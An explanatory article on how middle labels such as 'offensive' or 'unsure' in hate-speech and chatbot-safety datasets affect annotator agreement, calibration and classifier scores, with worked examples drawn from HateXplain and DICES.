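# Three-tier and binary labels for ambiguous harmful content

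## What a third label can mean and how labels are judged

Content moderation classifiers are programs that sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. Social media companies run them on posts, and AI companies run a newer kind, the guard model, on chatbot prompts and replies. Most of these classifiers learn from examples that people or other models have already labelled. Two labels are enough for this, but some datasets add a middle category for contested material, under names like "offensive", "unsure", "Needs Caution" or "Controversial". Since a platform usually has to either show a piece of text or block it, somebody later has to collapse the middle category, or merge it into safe or unsafe. Strict mode counts it as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe.

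An invented comment under a video reads, "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have kids." It contains no slur or threat. If an annotator (the person who assigns the label) has two options, they must pick safe or unsafe, and the label won't show any hesitation. With three options, they can put the comment in the middle. On a severity scale, which orders items by how harmful they are, it might go under "mild". Alternatively, the dataset's makers can keep two options, ask five people, and store all five answers, such as three for unsafe and two for safe.

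### Four reasons to pick the middle

The simplest explanation for an annotator picking the middle label is that they are unsure. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured this kind of doubt with pictures of digits, where offence and politics play no part. About six of their 480 annotators saw each picture and answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each of the ten digits. On average, 14% of a picture's annotators were unsure at least once when the picture showed ordinary handwriting, and 42% were when a model had generated it to be ambiguous. The researchers tried counting an "Unsure" as a full vote for the digit and as half a vote.

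Another explanation is missing context. The comment might answer a parent who has just boasted of hitting a child, or it might answer a disabled couple, and the annotator cannot work out which without reading the thread. Annotators seem to know this. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of crowd workers in which more than half wanted more context on confusing tasks, and over two-thirds thought it would help to know what the labels were for.

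People can also disagree without anyone being unsure. Three annotators may firmly call the comment hateful while two firmly call it only rude. Perspectivism is the view that such a split can be information worth keeping rather than an error to remove. A single annotator cannot observe the split, so someone who picks "Controversial" because others would argue about the comment is predicting how those people would react.

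Finally, a third label can mean that the harm is clear but small. An annotator can be quite certain that a comment is a mild insult, so a severity scale does not measure doubt. Annotators can still disagree about severity, as they often did when grading cyberbullying as mild, moderate or severe in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026).

The difference matters because each case needs a different remedy, and a dataset that gives them all the same label doesn't record which case applies. A more experienced annotator may resolve uncertainty, and the surrounding conversation may supply missing context. Neither will settle a disagreement over values, so someone has to decide whose view the classifier should follow. Mild harm may need only a mild response, such as a warning.

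Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, tested how language models, not people, handle a third label that can be read in two ways. They audited NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of 2,615 etiquette stories from 75 countries, on which a model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" to whether an action is acceptable. The "Neither" items pair a story with a norm from a different culture, so the intended meaning is "this norm does not apply". The prompt never explained that, and a model could also read "Neither" as "ambiguous". Even when shown the norm, seven models recognised only 47% of the "Neither" items on average. Adding a clause that defined the word raised this by 33 percentage points but lowered accuracy on the "Yes" and "No" items by 13 points. A clause that permitted "Neither" without defining it raised recognition to 66%, so more than half of the apparent improvement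 could have come from making the models readier to use the label.

### Applying a rubric or giving an opinion

The meaning of a middle label also depends on how annotators understand their task. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's creators write down one standard and the annotators apply it regardless of their own views. This suits a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, the annotators give their own judgment, so the dataset works like a survey of beliefs.

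Detailed guidelines can make annotators agree much more often. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had every group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of annotators in this group agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Its pairs agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech, and its agreement was no better than the descriptive group's, at 72.5% with a kappa of 0.15. Telling annotators to be objective apparently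 does little for agreement if the guidelines don't have enough detail to follow.

The researchers deliberately chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so the low figures are weak evidence about hate speech datasets in general. The high figure shows only that people can apply the same rubric, which may be a bad one.

All three groups had two labels. The same distinction determines how to read a third, middle label. If a rubric assigns insults without a protected target to the middle category, a middle label on the invented comment applies that rule, and a second annotator can check it. If annotators choose the middle category because they feel torn, a second annotator has no rule to check the label against. Many datasets fall between these cases, with a short definition of the category and much left to the annotator's judgment.

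In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat an observed label as the item's true label plus an error. They divide the error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and temporary noise from factors such as fatigue. In one example, annotators label claims "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Answering "Unverifiable" to a false claim that coffee cures depression counts as an error, because the basic model has one true label per item for all annotators. An extended version lets the true label differ from person to person, as it arguably does for hate speech, so a minority answer can be correct for the annotator who gave it. Repeated labels from the same people help to separate the components of the error, but moderation datasets rarely include them.

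Wording can affect annotators' judgments even when the rule is clear. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned. Annotators may think about the person who will be penalized. The label "unsafe" could well provoke the same reluctance, and a middle label would give reluctant annotators another option.

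### Agreement, and what merging does to it

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters them when one label is common: two people who each call 90% of items safe at random will still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. To find pₑ, one multiplies the two annotators' rates for each label and adds the products. Fleiss' kappa, which Röttger and colleagues used, extends the idea to more than two annotators.

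Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average observed distance between two labels of the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher can also choose the distance function, so that a disagreement between safe and unsafe counts more than one between safe and the middle label.

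Suppose two annotators label 100 items. Both choose safe for 50, middle for 5 and unsafe for 25. They split between safe and middle on 10 items and between middle and unsafe on the other 10. Each annotator gives the harsher label in half of each kind of split. Each therefore uses safe 55 times, middle 15 times and unsafe 30 times, and chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.15² + 0.30² = 0.415. Collapsing the middle category gives the other rows of the table.

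| Labels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, middle, unsafe | 80% | 41.5% | 0.66 |
| Strict mode: middle counts as unsafe | 90% | 50.5% | 0.80 |
| Loose mode: middle counts as safe | 90% | 58.0% | 0.76 |

Alpha for the three labels is also 0.66 if every disagreement counts the same. For the same annotations, it rises to 0.87 if the labels stand for 0, 1 and 2 and disagreements count by their squared difference. This is because the squared difference penalizes near misses less, and these annotators never confuse safe with unsafe.

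Raw agreement can never fall when categories merge. Two annotators who gave the same label still share a label afterwards, and some who differed now match. That makes the rise from 80% to 90% weak evidence that two labels are better than three. Kappa is less predictable because merging also raises chance agreement, or at least never lowers it. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that in any table with three or more categories, trivial cases aside, some merger raises kappa and another lowers it. Merging categories i and j raises it exactly when

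(pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ) / (pᵢ₊p₊ⱼ + pⱼ₊p₊ᵢ) > (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

The left side is how often annotators disagree by choosing these two labels, divided by how often they would do so by chance. The right side is the same ratio for all disagreements. In the example, the right side is 0.34, while the left side is 1.11 for middle and unsafe and 0.61 for safe and middle, so merging middle with either label raises kappa. Merging safe with unsafe would lower kappa to 0.22.

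An ordinary collapse can also lower kappa. In another hypothetical set of 100 items, both annotators call 60 safe, 20 middle and 6 unsafe. On the remaining 14, one chooses middle and the other unsafe, with each annotator choosing unsafe 7 times. Kappa for the three labels is 0.75. Strict mode removes every disagreement and gives 1.00. Loose mode removes none, raises chance agreement from 45% to 77%, and gives 0.38. Someone who saw only the loose figure would conclude that these annotators were poor.

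In published datasets, merging labels usually raises agreement between annotators. In *I'd rather just go to bed* (2020), a study of indirect answers to yes/no questions, merging finer labels into broader ones raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.61 to 0.76 and the share of items on which all five annotators agreed from 49% to 71%. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shopping, reduced four levels to two because some annotators favoured the extremes and others the intermediate options. This is reasonable, but it discards whatever the intermediate answers had recorded. Warrens advises against merging on statistical grounds alone, since the new scale may be more reliable but make less sense.

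### When annotators have no middle to choose

When three labels are collapsed into two, strict mode counts every middle item as unsafe, and loose mode counts every one as safe. An annotator with only two options would label some of these items safe and others unsafe, so collapsed labels differ from the ones annotators would have given in a binary task.

In the 100-item example, suppose the annotators kept all their safe and unsafe labels and had to resolve only the middle ones. They would still agree on the 75 items that both called safe or both called unsafe. They might agree on all, some or none of the other 25, so agreement under a forced choice could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. If each annotator tossed a coin for each middle item, the expected agreement would be 87.5% and kappa would be about 0.73, lower than after either collapse. Agreement could be higher if both leaned the same way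 for the same reasons. The three-way data don't show how the annotators would resolve these items.

It is doubtful that annotators apply the outer two labels in the same way once a third is available. The third may draw in items that they would otherwise have called safe without much thought. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes a related debate that survey researchers have had for years. Some hold that a "don't know" option invites respondents to skip the work of forming an opinion. Others reply that having no opinion is a legitimate answer, and that forcing people to give one makes the data worse.

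Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, ran the most direct test, on a hate speech task. Half of the annotators had a "don't know" option. According to Eckman and colleagues, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change, though so few choices could hardly have changed it. This counts against the fear that annotators will use an extra option to avoid hard decisions. But the result probably does not carry over to a label like "Controversial". Choosing "don't know" means admitting a failure, so annotators may be far more willing to choose "Controversial", which is a respectable judgment about the text.

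An uncertainty flag can be informative when annotators do use it. Eckman and colleagues describe a study of a different language task in which annotators marked themselves uncertain more often in some genres of text, and the model also performed poorly in those genres. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) analyses when offering an "unsure" option lets a project buy fewer labels. Confidence has to be linked to ability, so that the people who abstain are mostly those who would have been wrong. Otherwise, the project risks wasting its budget on abstentions.

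Changes much smaller than a new label can affect how annotators answer. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 tweets from a corpus whose original annotators had to treat hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive. The researchers thought that rule too restrictive and let a tweet be both. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of the task, which differed in whether the two questions shared a screen and in which came first. The share of tweets labeled hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, and the share labeled offensive language from 51.6% to 59.0%. Both shares were lowest when the questions appeared on one screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks. Models trained on the one-screen labels were also the worst at detecting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of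 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the rest. The experiment did not add or remove a middle option, but if the position of a question can shift the hate speech rate by several points, a new answer category could plausibly do as much.

Language models now do a good deal of labelling, and they are even more sensitive to task design than human annotators. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models under 12 task designs. When a model repeated a design, its labels were very stable, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between designs the median fell to 0.76, and agreement with the human majority was only 0.54. Estimates of how many tweets contained hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Task design alone produced a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, roughly twice that of the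 five human versions. So a model that gives the same middle label three times in a row has shown only that it is consistent under one prompt.

### Scoring a classifier against the labels

After annotation, whoever builds a classifier must decide whether to use hard or soft labels to train it and to evaluate it. A hard label is one category per item, usually the majority vote. A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each category. If three of five annotators call the comment about having kids unsafe, its hard label is "unsafe" and its soft label is 60% unsafe, 40% safe. The soft label shows how the annotators split but not why, and 60% unsafe does not mean the comment is moderately harmful.

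For hard labels the usual score is F1, here for the unsafe class. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 also depends on the choice between strict and loose mode. If one annotator's labels in the 100-item example are treated as the reference and the other's as the classifier's output, the same judgments give an F1 of 0.89 in strict mode and 0.83 in loose mode.

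F1 ignores how confident the classifier was. Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often the labelled outcome occurs: of the items to which a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of being unsafe, about 70% carry that label. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

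Bin m contains nₘ of the N predictions, with average confidence confₘ and accuracy accₘ. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 85% right, and 40 at 65% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Accuracy has to be measured against a target. Reiter and colleagues calculated ECE against several targets and found that the models' stated confidence tracked their own repeated answers more closely than it tracked human labels. A majority vote that hides a three-to-two split is also an unreliable target, as researchers studying cyberbullying severity have argued.

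The Brier score avoids bins and can use either kind of label:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − qᵢₖ)²

For item i and category k, p is the model's probability. With a hard label, q is 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others. With a soft label, q is the share of annotators who chose that category. A lower score is better. With two categories, some researchers count only the unsafe one, which halves the score. Suppose one model gives the comment a 60% chance of being unsafe and another gives it 99%. Against the hard label, the first model scores 0.32 and the second almost 0. Against the soft label, the first scores exactly 0 and the second 0.30.

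## Hate, offensive or normal: three-class labels in HateXplain

Many early datasets for hate speech detection put all sorts of crude language under a single hate label. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, argued that this made it hard to tell whether a classifier was detecting hate or just crude language, such as quoted rap lyrics or teenagers swearing at each other over video games. They therefore gave annotators three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. HateXplain, a dataset from 2020, uses the same three classes. Its makers published every annotator's answer, so other researchers can check how people used the offensive label.

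### Why "offensive" became its own label

Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that is meant to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They told annotators that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a tweet hateful. So "offensive" is a different category from hate, and an annotator can be quite sure that a tweet belongs in it. At least on paper, the two don't differ by severity, since a vicious insult to one person can be merely offensive and a feeble joke about an ethnic group may count as hate.

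The researchers searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech, and sampled about 25,000 tweets from users whose tweets contained them. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet, and it received the label that most of them chose. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate, while 76% were labelled offensive and about 17% neither.

The crowdsourcing platform, CrowdFlower, reported an agreement score of 92%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Annotators were unanimous on about two-thirds of the tweets. If the rest split two to one, any two annotators agreed only about 77% of the time, before correcting for chance. Annotators disagreed most about hate. About 70% of the offensive tweets had a unanimous vote, compared with only a quarter of the hateful ones.

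Davidson and colleagues' classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but for hate its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, so it missed almost 40% of the hateful tweets. It also labeled 5% of the offensive tweets as hateful, and because offensive tweets were so common, these mistakes made up around half of everything it flagged as hate. The figures may overstate its performance, because the researchers trained the final model on the whole dataset and then ran it on the same tweets.

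They also noticed that annotators treated racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist words as merely offensive, even though the definition of hate doesn't exclude women as targets. Collecting more votes from similar annotators wouldn't correct this, because most of them share the habit.

### Building HateXplain

For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab, a lightly moderated social network. They left out posts with links, pictures or videos because annotators might not see what those added. After a pilot with 621 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, they kept 253 for the main task. Three annotators labelled each post as hate, offensive or normal and named any group it targeted.

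The majority vote produced 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. The three annotators each chose a different label for another 919 posts, which the researchers excluded from their analysis. Nearly all the hateful posts came from Gab, where they made up 47% of posts, compared with 8% on Twitter. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46, which Mathew and colleagues considered high for hate speech data. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.42 for the same dataset.

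If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, annotators then marked the words that could justify that label, about five or six per post. The aim was to teach classifiers which words to attend to. Training BERT, a 2018 language model, on the marked words raised its accuracy on the three classes only from 69.0% to 69.8%.

### Where the annotators split

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, went back to the individual answers. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts and on 950 posts in the test set. (The researchers give the size of the test set as 1,892, but their own counts add up to 1,924, which is also the size of the copy that TensorFlow, a machine learning library, distributes.)

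In the test set, 67.9% of offensive posts were contested, compared with 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal ones. So for most posts labelled offensive, at least one annotator chose a different label. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, since the offensive label sits between the other two.

On 405 of the 950 contested posts (42.6%), the annotators chose only between "hate" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different thresholds for hate. An even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would have put the share at a third. But at least one annotator chose "normal" on each of the other 545 posts, and the researchers don't report how many of those splits were with "offensive" and how many with "hate". If three-quarters were with "offensive", annotators would have split between "normal" and "offensive" about as often as between "hate"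 and "offensive".

The format of the question may also have produced some of the splits. HateXplain's annotators had to pick one class, so anyone who found a post both hateful and offensive had to drop one label. Kern and colleagues let annotators choose both for Davidson's tweets, but the majority label for hate still depended on the layout of the task. Alpha between the five layouts was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. They suspect that seeing the two options side by side can make people over-examine the difference.

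### Misreading or a different threshold?

The dissenting annotators may have been careless. Muhumuza and colleagues tested this by comparing the words each annotator marked. They reasoned that an annotator who had misread a post should mark different words from the others. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of words both people marked divided by the number at least one of them marked.

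Muscato and colleagues give the example of a post that calls supporters of immigration and refugees idiots. Two annotators labeled it hate and one labeled it offensive. They list six words marked by one of the annotators who chose hate and eight marked by the annotator who chose offensive, including "idiot", which neither of the others marked. These two lists contain nine different words between them and share five, so their similarity is 0.56.

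On posts split between hate and offensive, pairs of annotators who chose different labels had an average similarity of 0.586, which was not significantly different from the 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. Of the pairs who disagreed, 58.2% had a similarity above 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these annotators mostly read the same content and judged it differently, though they don't rule out some noise.

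The test is weaker than it looks because annotators marked the words after the vote, to justify the label that had won. Mathew and colleagues tried to send each post back to its original annotators but could not always do so. A dissenter may therefore have been justifying a label they had rejected, or someone else may have marked the words. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* describes the marked words as a separate list from the annotators' IDs and labels. If everyone was justifying the same label, we would expect about the same overlap whether or not their original votes matched, which is what the test found.

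It is also unclear how much overlap to expect by chance. Muhumuza and colleagues count a similarity of 0.3 as substantial, and 73.1% of the pairs with different labels reached it. But when Mathew and colleagues simulated annotators who marked five words at random, the average similarity was already 0.36. That seems high, since random marking would give 0.13 in a post of 23 words, which is about the average length, although short posts would raise the figure. Slurs may also increase overlap, because they stand out even to somebody who is skimming.

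There is also direct evidence of labelling errors. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic. Some "normal" posts contained derogatory language about a group, and some "hate" posts had no clear target. The reviewers looked only at posts the model had apparently got wrong, so the 56% rate of problematic labels can't be applied to the whole dataset. Still, those 335 posts make up 17% of the test set. Disagreements among HateXplain's annotators probably reflect both errors and real differences of judgement, and nobody has established the proportions.

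### Three ways to train on split votes

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three BERT classifiers to test whether using the votes differently would help. One learned from hard labels (the majority vote) and another from soft labels (the vote shares). The third had a separate output layer, or head, for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and averaged the heads' probabilities to make a prediction.

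| Result on the test set | Hard labels | Soft labels | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, posts split only between hate and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, contested posts with an offensive majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
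| Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

All three models lost more than 20 points on contested posts. Soft labels did not significantly change the results for any contested group. The model with separate heads did best on agreed posts and worst on contested ones, and it correctly labelled only a quarter of the contested posts that most annotators had called offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging the heads can erase the minority views they had learned. Some heads also had very little training data.

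They conclude that the problem is in the labels and that no change to the training will fix it. That may be right, but accuracy is an awkward way to show it, because the correct answer is only the majority vote of three people. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Among panels of three that split on the post, 60% would have a majority for "hate". Even a model that predicted the true division exactly and always answered "hate" would match those panels only 60% of the time. The hard-label and soft-label models achieved about that on hate/offensive splits, so those models may have had little room to improve.

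Soft labels are meant to help a model predict how annotators divide, which accuracy doesn't measure. Muscato and colleagues measured it with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between the predicted and actual vote shares. They trained BERT on HateXplain with two methods that also use the marked words. With one method, soft labels cut the divergence from 0.180 to 0.118, while accuracy fell from 69.6% to 68.7%. With the other, the divergence rose from 0.125 to 0.139, while accuracy stayed at 70.4%. The soft versions also treated the marked words differently, so the labels alone may not explain either change.

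The confidence figures are the best evidence that majority labels do harm. If the hard-label model was at least as confident when right as when wrong, its average confidence on hate/offensive splits was at least 0.71, which is at least 11 points above its accuracy. Under the same assumption, the soft-label model was overconfident by at least 4 points. Muhumuza and colleagues describe the lower figure for separate heads as a gain in calibration. They may be right, but averaging 106 heads that disagree will also lower confidence on correct answers. They report neither ECE nor a Brier score, which would have shown whether calibration improved.

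### Merging offensive with hate or with normal

Researchers who reuse these datasets often want only two classes, but they disagree on what to do with the offensive class. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merges offensive with hate in both datasets. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, merges Davidson's offensive tweets with the harmless ones, while *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) drops those tweets. The choice greatly changes how much hate the data seem to contain, as the published label counts show.

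| Treatment of "offensive" | Hate in Davidson's tweets | Hate in HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with hate (strict mode) | 83% | 59% |
| Dropped | 26% | 43% |
| Merged with normal (loose mode) | 6% | 31% |

The choice of mode also determines which disagreements remain. Strict mode removes all 405 splits between hate and offensive, because both labels count as "unsafe". This reduces contested posts from 49% of the test set to 28%. Loose mode removes the splits between offensive and normal instead, and the 405 posts stay contested as splits between hate and not hate. Splits between hate and normal remain in both modes.

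The boundary between hate and offensive posts, which Muhumuza and colleagues worry about, matters only to someone who treats the two differently, so a platform that removes both can ignore it. Mathew and colleagues merged the two classes themselves when they tested their models for bias against particular groups.

*The Reliability Fallacy* (2025) applied strict mode to all 20,148 posts and found that annotators still disagreed on 6,387 of them and were unanimous on the other 13,761. It then trained one ALBERT model, a compact relative of BERT, on all the posts and another on only the unanimous ones. F1, averaged over both classes and weighted by their size, was 0.74 for the first model and 0.81 for the second. The paper attributes the improvement to cleaner training labels. But it also tested each model on the same version of the data it was trained on, so the second model's test contained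 no disputed posts. The result confirms that unanimous posts are easier to classify, but provides little evidence about whether removing the others from training helps.

### The proposal for a five-point scale

Muhumuza and colleagues prefer changing the annotation to changing the model. They mainly propose replacing the choice between hate and offensive with a scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5. They predict, but did not test, that annotators would disagree less at the boundary and that models would lose less accuracy on contested posts.

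A scale of harm may not help. More levels usually mean fewer exact matches between annotators, and annotators also often disagreed about the severity of cyberbullying. The scale would also measure how harmful a post is, not whether it is hate speech. A vicious personal insult might score 5 and a feeble ethnic joke 2, and a platform with a rule against hate speech would still have to decide which of them broke it.

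They also suggest sending contested posts to human reviewers and recruiting annotators from the groups the posts attack. Because reading abuse of one's own group is distressing, they want this work to be voluntary and properly paid, with mental health support. HateXplain has no demographic data on its annotators, so nobody can check whether the outvoted annotators belonged to those groups.

With only three annotators per post, a two-to-one split may reflect real disagreement or one person's mistake. A test of the scale would need more annotators, ideally with both formats randomly assigned on the same posts. It would also need newer models, since all three classifiers in the study were versions of BERT. Newer models also differ in where they draw the line for hate. Reiter and colleagues found that, on the same sample of Davidson's tweets, GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% hateful and GPT-4o-mini labeled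 39.8%. But those models followed a prompt and were not trained on annotators' votes, so it is unknown whether a modern classifier trained on HateXplain would have the same trouble with contested posts.

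## Safe, unsafe or unsure: the DICES conversation ratings

Unlike HateXplain, the 2023 dataset DICES records the gender, age and ethnicity of its annotators, known as raters, and at least 60 of them judged each of its chatbot conversations. Its middle option, "Unsure", records a rater's uncertainty instead of describing the content as HateXplain's "Offensive" does.

### From sixteen questions to one rating

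Both parts of the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) come from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. DICES-990 contains 990 conversations. Its 173 raters came from the United States and India, and each rated only some of the conversations, so each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. For DICES-350, 123 American raters each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same rating. The remaining 104 raters were 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Almost half belonged to Gen Z, the youngest age group.

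Raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to a list of questions, 16 in DICES-350 and 24 in DICES-990. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations such as promoting a brand. Raters also answered a separate question about whether the conversation made sense and was on a familiar topic, so they could report a lack of knowledge without using "Unsure".

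The researchers turned each rater's answers into one overall rating. The rating was unsafe if any answer was "Yes", unsure if there was no "Yes" but at least one "Unsure", and safe only if every answer was "No". Of the 36,400 overall ratings in DICES-350, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

That 6% understates how often raters hesitated, because one "Yes" overrides any number of "Unsure" answers. It also reflects doubt about individual questions rather than the reply as a whole, so a rater who finds a reply harmless but can't tell whether it promotes a celebrity counts as unsure. Under the same rule, someone who wrongly clicks "Yes" on 1% of questions would rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict people's answers, presents the DICES-990 ratings as replies to one question about whether the chatbot's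 response seemed unsafe overall. Raters who were actually asked that question might have chosen "Unsure" more or less often.

### One conversation, 104 raters

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 35 called the conversation safe, 61 called it unsafe and 8 were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

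The label for this conversation depends on who votes and how their votes are combined. The table applies three rules, with thresholds chosen for illustration.

| Rule | All 104 raters | 25 White raters | 23 Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if more than half say unsafe | Unsafe | Not unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe if at least 30% say unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Contested unless two-thirds agree on safe or unsafe | Contested | Contested | Unsafe |

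The majority vote does not show that 43 people did not call the reply unsafe. The 30% rule prevents a majority from outvoting a group that sees a danger, but it deliberately favours caution, since the 34% who said safe are also a substantial minority and get no such protection. A contested label records that people disagreed but not who was on each side, and it would mark as doubtful a reply that most of the Black raters considered unsafe. Counting the eight unsure raters as either safe or unsafe changes none of the three results for the full pool.

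Few projects can afford 104 raters per conversation. If five of these raters were chosen at random, at least three would have rated this conversation unsafe about 66% of the time. The figure would be 23% for five of the White raters and 86% for five of the Black raters.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration. With groups of about 25 people, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in a few of the 350 conversations.

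### Looking for patterns across groups

To test whether groups differ in general, Homan and colleagues fitted Bayesian multilevel models to 101,286 overall ratings by 252 raters, covering both parts of DICES. The models assume that behind each rating lies a hidden score for how unsafe the conversation seemed to that rater:

score = conversation effect + rater effect + group effects + noise

A low score produces a safe rating, a middle score an unsure rating, and a high score an unsafe rating. The model is multilevel because it includes conversation and rater effects, which stop it from treating hundreds of ratings by one strict person as independent evidence about that person's group. Because the model is Bayesian, each estimate comes with a credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right. An "intersectional" version also lets the effect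 of gender, age or education vary between ethnic groups.

The researchers placed "unsure" in the middle for convenience, but doing so assumes that someone who cannot judge a reply is halfway to calling it unsafe. The resulting band is narrow, about a quarter of the noise's standard deviation.

Age had the clearest effect, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. (One sentence in the paper is worded the other way round, but the coefficients and the graph both show this pattern.) The lynching conversation was an exception, with 67% of raters from Generation X or older calling it unsafe, compared with 55% of Gen Z. Women gave more unsafe ratings than men among White and South Asian raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. The evidence that the gender gap differs from the one among White raters is stronger for East Asian raters than for South Asian raters, for whom the interval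 includes no difference.

In Homan and colleagues' simpler model, which has no combinations of factors, South Asian raters have an odds ratio of 3.1 for harsher ratings compared with White raters, with an interval from 2.2 to 4.4. This doesn't support their conclusion that ethnicity matters only in combination with other factors. In their intersectional model, the estimate for ethnicity alone applies only to a reference group, such as men in one round of data collection, so a weak result there does not mean that ethnicity has little effect overall.

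Experts had graded some conversations from benign to extreme. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters it rose by 11 percentage points. There were only ten Indigenous raters, so it would be unwise to generalise from them.

Demographics also left most of the variation between individuals unexplained. On the researchers' scale, the spread between raters fell from 2.33 without demographic terms to 2.25 in the full intersectional model. That model probably leaves out the 44 people who did not state their ethnicity. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) likewise found only a weak demographic signal in DICES. Groups can therefore differ on average even though knowing a person's group does little to predict how they will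 rate a conversation.

### The same approach with images

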